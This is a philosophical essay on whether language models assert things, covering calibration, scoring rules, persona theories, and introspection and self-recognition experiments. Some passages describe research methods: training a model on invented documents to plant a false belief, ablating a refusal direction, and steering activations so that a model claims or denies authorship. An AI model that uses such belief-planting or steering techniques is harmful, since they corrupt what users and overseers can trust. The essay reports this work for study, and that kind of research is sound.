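Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two senses of the word "mean". In what Grice calls the natural sense, spots on a child's skin may mean measles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example "Smoke means fire" and explains that in such cases one state of affairs indicates another through some causal connection. Nobody means anything by the spots, and if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles after all. In the other sense, three rings on a bus bell mean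 that the bus is full. The conductor means something by the rings, and they still mean that the bus is full even if he has miscounted.

Grice also compares two ways of letting a man know that his wife is too friendly with someone. A photograph of the pair will make him suspicious even if he comes across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks whoever drew it wanted to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

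A base model's encyclopedia entry looks like the drawing because it consists of words, but it works more like the photograph. People wrote that Canberra is Australia's capital because it is, their writing shaped the network's weights, and the weights make "Canberra" the likely next word. A reader can rely on this causal chain without supposing that anyone is trying to inform her.

Generated text carries information through a weaker connection than natural meaning in Grice's sense, which is never false. If the software happens to draw "Sydney", the entry doesn't naturally mean that Sydney is the capital. A generated "Canberra" only makes it more likely that the capital is Canberra, just as a falling barometer makes rain more likely without guaranteeing it.

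### Using a base model as an instrument

If a geographer tells you that the capital is Canberra, you can take her word for it. You need some reason to think that she is honest and competent, but you don't need to know how she found out, and if she misleads you, you can complain to her. Someone who reads a thermometer relies instead on a connection between the reading and the temperature, and she has to know enough about that connection to interpret the reading. A thermometer can be useful even if it is always wrong. If she knows it reads three degrees too high, she can subtract three. We sometimes treat people this way too. A doctor who hears a patient slur the words "I'm fine" may learn a lot from the sentence without believing it.

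Mallory, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, thinks we learn from chatbots much as we learn from instruments. When we put a thermometer in a certain place at a certain time, we in effect ask it how warm it is there and then. Writing a prompt for a base model is equivalent to choosing the place. A reading of 30 degrees is little use to someone who doesn't know whether the thermometer was in the garden or in a broken fridge. Readers of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" similarly need to know what kind of document it comes from to learn much from it.

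Suppose a reader has narrowed the capital down to Canberra or Sydney and thinks each equally likely. She can update on a generated sentence with the usual rule for evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{Canberra}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{Canberra})}{P(\text{Sydney})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{capital is Canberra})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{capital is Sydney})}$$

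The last fraction depends on which author the context implies. Suppose that in reference entries the model names the right city 90% of the time and the other city 6% of the time. If the entry names Canberra, the odds that Canberra is the capital become 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the text is instead dialogue from a character who guesses blindly, the city he names doesn't depend on which one is the capital, so the reader learns nothing.

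The comic contestant is more useful than the blind guesser. Suppose the story requires him to be wrong, so the model has him name the right city 10% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time. When he answers "Sydney", the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of Canberra. A reader who knows these rates can learn something true from his false answer, as she could from a thermometer with a known fault, but she couldn't learn it by taking anyone's word.

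All of this requires her to see the context. In the earlier example with two possible authors, a single false statement about Canada cut the probability of "Canberra" from 0.91 to 0.36. Someone who finds a generated sentence on its own, as the student did, can't tell whether the prompt contained a similar statement.

She also needs to know about the instrument itself. Mallory's questions include how reliable the training data are, how much the system distorts them, and whether it produces true sentences more readily than false ones. BERT, an early language model, does not when the sentences contain a negation. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a user can make a model's answers look almost perfectly consistent by sampling only from the most probable tokens. If she asks the same question a hundred times and gets "Canberra"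 every time, the consistency may come from the sampling settings rather than the model. The frequency of each answer reflects the learned probabilities only at a temperature of 1 with no such restriction.

### Why prediction training produces usable probabilities

The reader could learn more from the network's probabilities than from the single sentence she has used so far, if those probabilities are accurate. The way developers train base models gives some reason to think they are.

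A network's average logarithmic error is lowest when the probability it gives a token matches how often people write that token. Not every penalty has this feature. If 70% of writers continue a document with "Canberra", the average logarithmic penalty is lowest when the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 70%. If the penalty is instead 1 minus the probability given to the token that came next, the average is lowest when the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 100%.

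| Probability given to "Canberra" | Log penalty if "Canberra" comes next | Log penalty if it doesn't | Average log penalty | Average simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.304 |

Under the simple penalty, exaggeration pays. The more confident the network is in the likelier answer, the lower its average penalty, and it does best by going all the way to 1. Under the logarithmic penalty, raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 saves a little in the 70% of cases where "Canberra" comes next but costs much more in the other 30%. In general, giving probability $p$ when the true frequency is $q$ adds this much to the average:

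$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The sum is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Some use such rules to evaluate human forecasters, because a forecaster can't expect to do better by announcing a number she doesn't believe.

A network can give an answer a probability of 0.7 for two reasons. Writers may disagree, so that 30% of the documents name another city. Or every atlas may agree on the capital of some small territory, but the network hasn't stored it reliably. In the second case, the network can't distinguish this question from many similar ones. Its error over the whole group is lowest when the probability it gives its top answers matches how often those answers are right in the text. So the penalty discourages overconfidence, even though nobody has labelled the questions the network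 can't answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

This argument covers single tokens, but the reader wants to know how likely an answer is to be right. A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Training doesn't group these wordings together, so it isn't obvious that their combined probability will match how often the answer is right.

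Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are calibrated. They gave each model five example questions with answers, followed by a new question, sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, and grouped the replies that gave the same answer. A simple program extracted the final number from most mathematics replies. Another language model reduced the remaining replies to short answers and, for factual questions, judged which of these matched. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and its answer counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

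Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why base models might pass this test. Suppose a model is only right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. One simple change would lower its error. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it could reduce the probability of every reply in the largest group by the same factor, until the group's total is 60%, and share out the rest among the other replies. The relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" would stay the same. By the formula above, the change would save

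$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the link holds in both directions. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would lower its error.

The rest of Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to make, and then ask when this one is easy. A base model produces one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely it has to adjust the probability of the first token, before the wording of the answer is fixed. For that, its internal state has to contain an estimate of how likely it is to end up with each answer, but not which answer is correct. They prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if these estimates were available, but they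 don't prove that training would find it.

Their account leads to three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
2. Instruction tuning that uses rewards or preferences can break the calibration, because it no longer minimises the logarithmic error.
3. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model's state before the first token may not contain an estimate of where the reasoning will end.

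They tested more than 60 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and a few others. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models at the time). The examples in the prompt led the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with written reasoning first. This gave over 650 combinations of model, dataset and style.

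The results supported the first prediction. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. A small model that knows little can still be calibrated if it spreads its replies over many answers when it doesn't know. Similarly, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

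Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were too confident. Another comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), also found that instruction tuning made models more accurate but worse calibrated. To see which kind of tuning causes the miscalibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated, while the base version and one trained only to imitate example responses were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this because imitation training uses the same logarithmic error as pretraining.

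However, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that imitation training made several models clearly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They suggest this happened because the exam differs too much from the examples used in tuning. Both results could be right, because the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on questions similar to those a model trained on. Keeping the same penalty therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on other questions.

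The third prediction also held, but in an unexpected direction. Base models that reasoned step by step about school mathematics were underconfident. Over 50 attempts at a problem, the most common answer was almost always right but often well short of unanimous. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics alone doesn't explain the underconfidence. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems.

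The researchers also trained a small add-on for each of five sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. When the add-on predicted poorly, which happened mostly with step-by-step reasoning, the model was usually poorly calibrated too. This result supports the explanation better than the first prediction alone, because other theories might also predict that base models are calibrated.

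### What calibration doesn't guarantee

Whether a model is calibrated depends on which questions it is tested on. If a model answers 50 questions about Europe and 50 about Oceania, all with 70% confidence, and gets 48 of the European questions right and 22 of the others, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But a reader who relies on its answers about Oceania will be wrong more often than not.

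Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that assigns a high probability to a popular superstition may predict the text very well, even though that probability greatly overestimates how likely the superstition is to be true.

The five examples in each prompt also mattered, because their answers were all correct and so implied a knowledgeable author. The experiments therefore show that a base model's probabilities match the truth when the prompt is well chosen, but not that they do so in the middle of a comic story, where there is no reason to expect it.

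Even with good questions and a good prompt, a reader can't tell from a single generated sentence how confident the model was. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" looks the same whether 49 of 50 replies give that answer or only 15 do. A human writer who was unsure might add "I think". A base model might add it too, but only because people who write that kind of document often do. Most of the evidence also concerns short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long answers to scientific questions, treats it as an open problem whether grouping by meaning still works when an answer has many interdependent steps.

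### Does the model assert its probabilities?

These results suggest a better defence of the idea that base models assert things. Perhaps they assert their probabilities rather than their sentences. A classroom exercise from the University of Southern California (USC, 2026) teaches students that the model's actual output at each step is a distribution over words. If the network asserts anything, that distribution seems the natural candidate.

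This view avoids several objections to treating the sentences as assertions. The network doesn't contradict itself when it gives "Canberra" a high probability in an encyclopedia and a low one in a comic story, because the forecasts are about different documents. A wrong word that comes up by chance isn't the network's mistake. Most importantly, the network's output now has something it is supposed to match, because training rewards the probabilities for being accurate. Butlin and Viebahn's objection that base models' outputs lack descriptive functions is plausible for the sentences, but less so for the probabilities. A forecast of 0.9 where the frequency is 0.7 is wrong in much the way that a barometer can be wrong.

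#### What the claim would be about

When the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.85, the most literal reading is that this word has an 85% chance of coming next. That makes sense during training, because the document already has a next word. During generation, there is no next word until the software draws one using the network's own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the forecast would therefore be correct whatever the number was, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain would be correct if the forecaster's assistant then made it rain with that probability.

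The forecast can be wrong only if it is about something else, such as how people continue documents like this one, but then it isn't about Australia. Reading it as a claim about Australia requires a link between the model's probabilities and events in the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that token probabilities match the chances of events only if the training text reports those events faithfully and in the right proportions. Training text usually doesn't, because people mention what they think is worth mentioning. As a result, models can come to associate bananas with green more strongly than the colors of real bananas justify.

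Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. There are at least three probabilities that a model might reasonably give to "heads":

- People may write "heads" more often than coins land that way, say 80% of the time. A model that predicts text well should then give it 0.8.
- If the documents are guesses about the next toss, sensible writers will always guess heads, because that makes them right 60% of the time. Guessing heads only 60% of the time would make them right on just 52% of tosses. A model that predicts these documents well should give "heads" a probability of 1.
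- A model that reports the chance of the event should give it 0.6.

In the cases where Nakkiran and colleagues found that the probabilities match the world, the probabilities also match the text, because the reference answers are what a well-informed author would write. A defender who calls them claims about the world therefore can't rely on these cases. To find out which the probabilities measure, we have to look at cases where the text and the world differ. In the school quizzes, the 0.4 that training favours for "Canberra" is exactly right as a claim about what people write there, but terrible as a claim about the capital of Australia.

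Turning token probabilities into claims about the world is difficult even without misleading documents. Keeling and Street try several ways of getting from a model's probabilities to its confidence in a proposition. If the prompt is "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", we might take the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence, but "yes" and "absolutely" also express agreement. We could add up the probabilities of all such words and ignore irrelevant ones such as "triangle", but that still leaves words like "probably". If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of confidence. The numbers also change if we ask "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", although the proposition is the same. *Are language models rational?* acknowledges, before proposing its own measure, that the probabilities concern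 the next token rather than the strength of a belief.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) treats this as a measurement problem. In its example, a model given a patient's record assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a rewording that adds no information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total is still 0.60. Dixon proposes that users decide in advance which phrases count as the same state, use cases with a known probability to work out what a total of 0.60 implies, and test the result on new cases. A total of 0.60 for urgent phrases might correspond to a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent.

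This seems a sensible way to use a language model, and it resembles marking a scale on a thermometer tube. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, but someone has to work out which height corresponds to 20 degrees. If Dixon's procedure produces the statement "there is a 51% chance that this case is urgent", the person who built and tested the scale has a better claim than the model to be the statement's author.

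Wagner and Abend instead recommend having the model write the probability in words or figures. That may work well for an assistant. But for a base model, "There is a 60% chance of heads" is just another sentence with its own probability of coming next, and the defender of this view has already given up the claim that the model's sentences are assertions.

#### Who the claim would be for

During pretraining, a network computes a set of probabilities for every position in every document. If each set were an assertion, a base model would make trillions of assertions that nobody reads.

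An encyclopedist writes for readers, even though she doesn't know who they will be. No part of a base model's calculation is meant for anyone in that way. A researcher can still display the probabilities on her screen and learn from them, but her learning doesn't depend on recognising that anyone wants her to believe something. She would learn just as much if a colleague had left them there by accident, which is Grice's test for the photograph.

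The model's probabilities wouldn't be assertions even if they were its degrees of belief, as the defender might claim. A woman who looks out of her window and becomes 70% confident that it will rain hasn't asserted anything until she tells somebody. Keeling and Street think it is at least plausible that language models have degrees of belief, though they find the evidence inconclusive.

#### Is a training penalty a sanction?

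Developers describe the prediction error in training as a penalty, and the network changes in response to it. That sounds like the sanctions that Butlin and Viebahn require for assertion, which lead speakers to care about being right. Schlangen (2025) similarly said in a keynote talk that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences. A bad prediction in training does have consequences, because the weights change.

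But the penalty isn't like a sanction. People are sanctioned for doing something wrong, whereas the network incurs a penalty on every token, even when its forecast is perfect. If a word's true frequency is 0.7 and the network forecasts exactly that, its average penalty is still 0.611, and the penalty is 1.204 whenever another word comes next. Nobody could fairly punish a forecaster for rain when she had correctly put the chance at 30%. The closest thing to a sanction would be the avoidable part of the penalty, such as the average of 0.154 that a network adds by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7. The training program doesn't separate that part out, and usually couldn't, because nobody knows the true frequency.

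Butlin and Viebahn also require that the sanctions come from agents with whom the speaker interacts, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. During pretraining, no one decides whether to trust the network. A program computes the network's error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This resembles their imaginary thermometer that recalibrates itself, except that people press the button on the thermometer. There is no more reason to think that a high error is bad for the network than that a wrong reading is bad for the thermometer.

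The penalties also come too early to make the model answerable for the forecasts it gives in use. Pretraining is over by then, and the weights normally stay the same however badly the model forecasts. The penalties explain why the model's probabilities are accurate, just as a factory's tests explain why its thermometers are accurate.

#### A forecaster and a barometer

Calibration doesn't make a forecast an assertion. Imagine a town with a human weather forecaster and an automatic station. The station measures air pressure and displays a probability of rain, using a formula that its designer fitted to twenty years of records by minimising the logarithmic error. Over the following year, both are perfectly calibrated. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which each assigned a 70% chance of rain.

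Only the forecaster has told anyone that it would probably rain. If she hears on Monday evening that a storm has changed direction, she can withdraw her forecast for Tuesday. Farmers who cut their hay on her advice can ask her what went wrong. She can also decide that the station's formula doesn't handle sea fog well and announce 40% instead of the station's 70%. If the station shows 70% because a spider has built a nest in the sensor, someone cleans the sensor, but nobody expects the station to retract the figure.

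A base model is like the station in these respects, except that the station's formula is fitted to the rain. A station that worked like a base model would have a formula fitted to what the local newspapers printed about the weather. If the newspapers exaggerated every storm, the display could be perfectly calibrated to their headlines, and people deciding whether to take an umbrella would have to correct for the exaggeration.

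## What would have to change for a model to begin asserting?

The automatic weather station would come closer to the human forecaster if its owners fitted its formula to the rain instead of the newspapers, and closer still if it could withdraw a figure that came from a spider's nest. A base model could change in similar ways. The main theories of assertion suggest four changes that would matter:

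- The same speaker would have to appear in different contexts, so that a statement could express somebody's view and somebody could stand behind it.
- Training would have to select the model's sentences for being true, which would give them a descriptive function.
- The model would have to treat the sentences it produces differently from those that other people put into the text, as each participant does in Hamblin's picture of a dialogue.
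- The model would have to answer for its sentences later, which on Butlin and Viebahn's view means that others can sanction it.

Post-training is the natural place to look for these changes because it turns base models into chatbots, which people readily describe as telling them things. Researchers have measured something close to each change except answering later. They often write that models "recognise", "report" or "disown" text. Here those verbs describe only output, because a model can produce the words "I wrote that" without asserting anything.

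### One speaker across contexts

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Anthropic's shorter statement of the view, *Persona selection model*, calls a base model's performance of the Assistant "pure roleplay". People who accept this view disagree about what the rest of the network does after post-training. At one extreme, some think the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, some think it is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and that any aims belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure which is closer to the truth. The difference matters for assertion because the Assistant's sentences are more like an actor's lines if there is an agent behind the mask.

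One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant is more than one character among many. They wrote a user's message that gives the model an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads and asks for a script for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the message, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically split about evenly between the two.

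The Assistant's preferences affect the text even when the model is writing the user's words. When the user reports a coin toss, the base model's even odds are a better forecast than odds shifted by those preferences. This is an odd step towards asserting, because a speaker whose preferences change what other people in the text report isn't keeping its own statements separate from theirs.

The Assistant mostly disappears outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it continued the line as part of a programmer's notebook file. Models are also liable to "drift" away from the Assistant within a conversation, according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of where the Assistant lies among the characters a network can represent. Emotional conversations are one trigger. Marks and colleagues add that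 the direction in a network's activity that marks the Assistant already exists in base models, where it represents helpful human characters. Post-training therefore seems to have given prominence to a character that base models could already represent.

The Assistant has the same character in every conversation, but it doesn't remember earlier ones unless the developer has added some kind of memory. Two users who ask for the capital of Australia will both be told "Canberra", much as they would if they asked two clerks who had learned from the same manual. That shared character may be enough for a stable view, but it is less clear that it is enough for one person to have given both answers.

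### Predicting a character or being one

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of articles saying that the chatbot mistakenly believes the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note about an Alibaba chatbot, describes two hypotheses that lead to different answers.

On the predictor hypothesis, the network predicts what the character called Qwen3 would say, including any mistakes. Asked for the capital of Australia, it should answer "Sydney" when its instructions identify it as Qwen3, and "Canberra" when they identify it as another assistant, such as Claude. On the just-persona hypothesis, there is no predictor apart from the character. The network uses everything it has stored to do what Qwen3 cares about, which includes giving people correct answers, so it should answer "Canberra" under either name.

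If the predictor hypothesis is right, a chatbot's answer is still a line written for a character, like the contestant's in the comic story. It makes more sense to ask whether the speaker means what it says under the just-persona hypothesis, because the speaker then knows everything the network knows.

The researchers mostly used obscure facts from biochemistry. In one experiment, about 20,000 invented documents reported that Qwen3 wrongly thinks a certain enzyme complex works without lipoic acid. None of the documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake. The researchers trained the model on these documents, mixed with twice as many ordinary web pages, and then questioned it under several sets of instructions.

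Whatever name its instructions gave it, the model now said that Qwen3 held the false belief, and it gave the false answer itself more often when that name was Qwen3. *To what extent is Qwen3 32B predicting its persona*, a copy of the note with readers' comments, includes sample answers that the researchers picked as extreme examples. In them, the model says as "Qwen" that the complex doesn't need lipoic acid, citing invented recent research, but says as "Claude" that lipoic acid is essential.

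That looks like prediction, but other results don't:

- The model voiced the false belief much less when it could hurt someone, as with a belief about the conditions in which a toxic gas forms.
- One harmless false belief, about haemoglobin, hardly took hold at all. Another, that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, appeared just as often under the name Claude.
- When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model said that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't voice it.
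- The researchers also taught the model facts from 2025, together with the fact that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A consistent predictor would have made Qwen3 plead ignorance nearly every time. It did so on only 5% or 6% of questions, compared with 2% under the name Claude.

The researchers conclude that the model is somewhat like a predictor but mostly "just being Qwen-3". The evidence for both parts of that conclusion is weaker than this suggests. The evidence for prediction is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 in the documents, and following an instruction isn't the same as predicting a character. The evidence for "just being Qwen-3" is weaker because, as a reader's comment on the note suggests, the network might still predict the character, while post-training has added something like a filter against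 false or harmful sentences. A filtered predictor would also express fewer harmful beliefs, even if nothing in the network cared about users.

The study has no base model for comparison either. It assumes, as most people do, that base models are predictors, so it can't show how much post-training changed the model it tested.

### Does "I" describe the network?

If someone asks a base model to speak as itself, it continues with whatever usually follows such a request. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether that continuation reflects anything happening inside the network. The researchers took the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, and added it to the network's activity partway through its layers. In the prompt, they told the model that they might do this and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

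When asked whether it detected a planted concept, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B output "yes" in about 40% of the trials with one and 42% of the trials without one. Its "yes" therefore gave no information about what was happening in the network. In one comparison, the post-trained version output "yes" in 10.8% of trials with a planted concept and in none of the trials without one. It missed about nine concepts in ten, but its "yes" was evidence that a concept had been planted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an earlier study of Claude models, also found that base models did no better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of planted concepts with no false alarms.

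Checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B show when the change happens. After training to imitate example responses, the model still raised many false alarms. They fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then ran their own versions of this training:

| Training | "Yes" with a planted concept minus "yes" without one (points) |
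|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the imitation checkpoint | +14.4 |
| The same, with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected responses reversed | −21.8 |
| More imitation, using only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO, starting from the base model | +8.4 |

The ability to tell whether a concept has been planted seems to come from the contrast between better and worse responses, since imitating the better ones alone doesn't help. The topic of the responses mattered little, and preference data from any single domain produced at least some of this ability.

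Post-training also seems to suppress some of this ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only to 7.3%. They suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, only some of a chatbot's sentences about itself depend on the network's state, and it learned to produce the others regardless of that state.

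On Bernard Williams's view, an asserter decides to say something that does or doesn't mirror what she believes. This is possible only if what she says can depend on her internal state. These experiments show that preference training creates such a dependence for one unusual kind of sentence, but they don't show that it exists for a sentence like "I'm sure the capital is Canberra".

### Selecting for truth

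Pretraining rewards likely text, while the stages of post-training use different standards. Imitation training still rewards likely text, but the examples are answers that somebody chose for their quality. Preference training rewards what people like, or what a second model predicts they will like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and rewards the correct ones. This comes closest to selecting for truth, but it covers few of the subjects that chatbots write about. Preferences are a poorer guide to truth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a finding that the models used to score responses often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

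The same study compared six models before and after post-training on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Its measure of calibration sorts a model's confidence in each answer option into ten bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

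Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. A band in which the model is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points, and bands with more answers count for more.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, chat format | Error: base | Error: tuned, no chat format | Error: tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
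| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

After tuning, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the tuning, since the error was already much higher without the chat format.

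Selection for truth could itself make a model's probabilities less accurate, so this effect doesn't show that post-training moves models away from the truth. If training simply rewards correct answers, it favours exaggeration, as the simple penalty did, because the network scores highest by always giving the answer that its information best supports. People do the same. A traveller who is 70% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra tells everyone that it is Canberra, rather than telling three people in ten that it is Sydney. When a model's outputs stop being samples from its forecast, their probabilities no longer measure how likely each one is to be true, which is what we would expect from a system that had begun to give answers.

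The researchers tested the models' confidence by asking them to judge whether an answer was true, give a percentage, or choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". On every measure, all six models were worse calibrated after tuning in the chat format than their base versions. For Gemma 3 27B, the error on true-or-false judgments rose from 4.3 to 31.8 points. The base models were still poorly calibrated when they stated percentages, with errors of between 17 and 52 points.

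The results fit a training process that selects for correct answers more than for accurate statements of their certainty. They can't establish that the answers have a descriptive function, because that depends on why training favoured the answers, not on how often they are right. For example, a model trained only to predict excellent textbooks would also do well on an exam.

### Reading its own text

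A person who is handed two pages can usually tell which one she wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for something similar in how certain a model is while it reads. They measured this with entropy, which is computed from the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. If two words are equally likely and no other word is possible, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one of the two has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

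Five chatbots answered the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work. The researchers then ran every answer through every chatbot and averaged the entropy of the chatbot's predictions across each answer. All five had their lowest entropy on their own answers. In a wider set of models, the effect was essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At around 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on other models' text. A drop of 0.4 nats is about the same as going from three equally likely words to two.

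The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap when it read the same answers, but the tuned version had written the answers that counted as the base model's own. Olmo 3 32B allows a fairer comparison, because each checkpoint read text it had generated itself. G. and Lindsey found that the base model had essentially no entropy advantage on its own text. After imitation training, the model had lower entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy in the user's turn or without a chat format. Preference training extended the advantage to all three settings, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards widened it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a base model's answers may wander more than a chatbot's, which would make them harder for any reader to predict.

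It is also doubtful that low entropy amounts to recognition. A model's own text consists of tokens that it considered likely, so it rarely meets a surprise there. Even in a base model, unsurprising text leads to more confident predictions. To measure this, G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and compared the model's entropy before and after. If $S$ is the surprise of the added token (the negative logarithm of its probability) and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy, the results roughly follow a straight line:

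$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model draws tokens from its own probabilities, their average surprise equals $H$, so the first term averages about zero. The slope $a$ was similar in base and tuned models. For ordinary web text, $\beta$ was close to zero in both kinds of model, but it was strongly negative for a tuned model in the chat format. In that format, the model became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

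Post-training has therefore added something that depends on the chat format. Some or all of the remaining difference between a model's own text and other text could arise because its own text is more predictable to it. That wouldn't require the model to recognize the text as its own, just as most people can read their own handwriting more easily than a stranger's without noticing whose it is.

### Telling its own text from other people's

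Asking a model whether it wrote something is a more direct test. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) did this with a small chatbot in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They showed it summaries and continuations, some its own and some by people, and counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's. Guessing would score 50%. The chatbot scored between 52.3% and 65.8% on four sets of texts and was reliably above chance on three of them. Its base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

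The chatbot may have recognised a type of writer more than an individual. In another version of the test, Ackerman and Panickssery had it choose between two texts trimmed to the same length. It could still tell its own writing from people's, but mostly not from other chatbots'. They also found a direction in its internal activity that controlled its answer. By pushing the activity one way or the other along that direction, they could make the chatbot claim or deny having written almost any text, whoever had written it.

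*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a larger study of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, supports the same point more strongly. G. instructed the model to write one-sentence summaries of news articles as each of 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate or a dragon. The unmodified Assistant then judged whether it had written them. It gave a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and a similar one for the base model's. It gave 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The same network had written both, so the Assistant was judging whether a text sounded like the Assistant.

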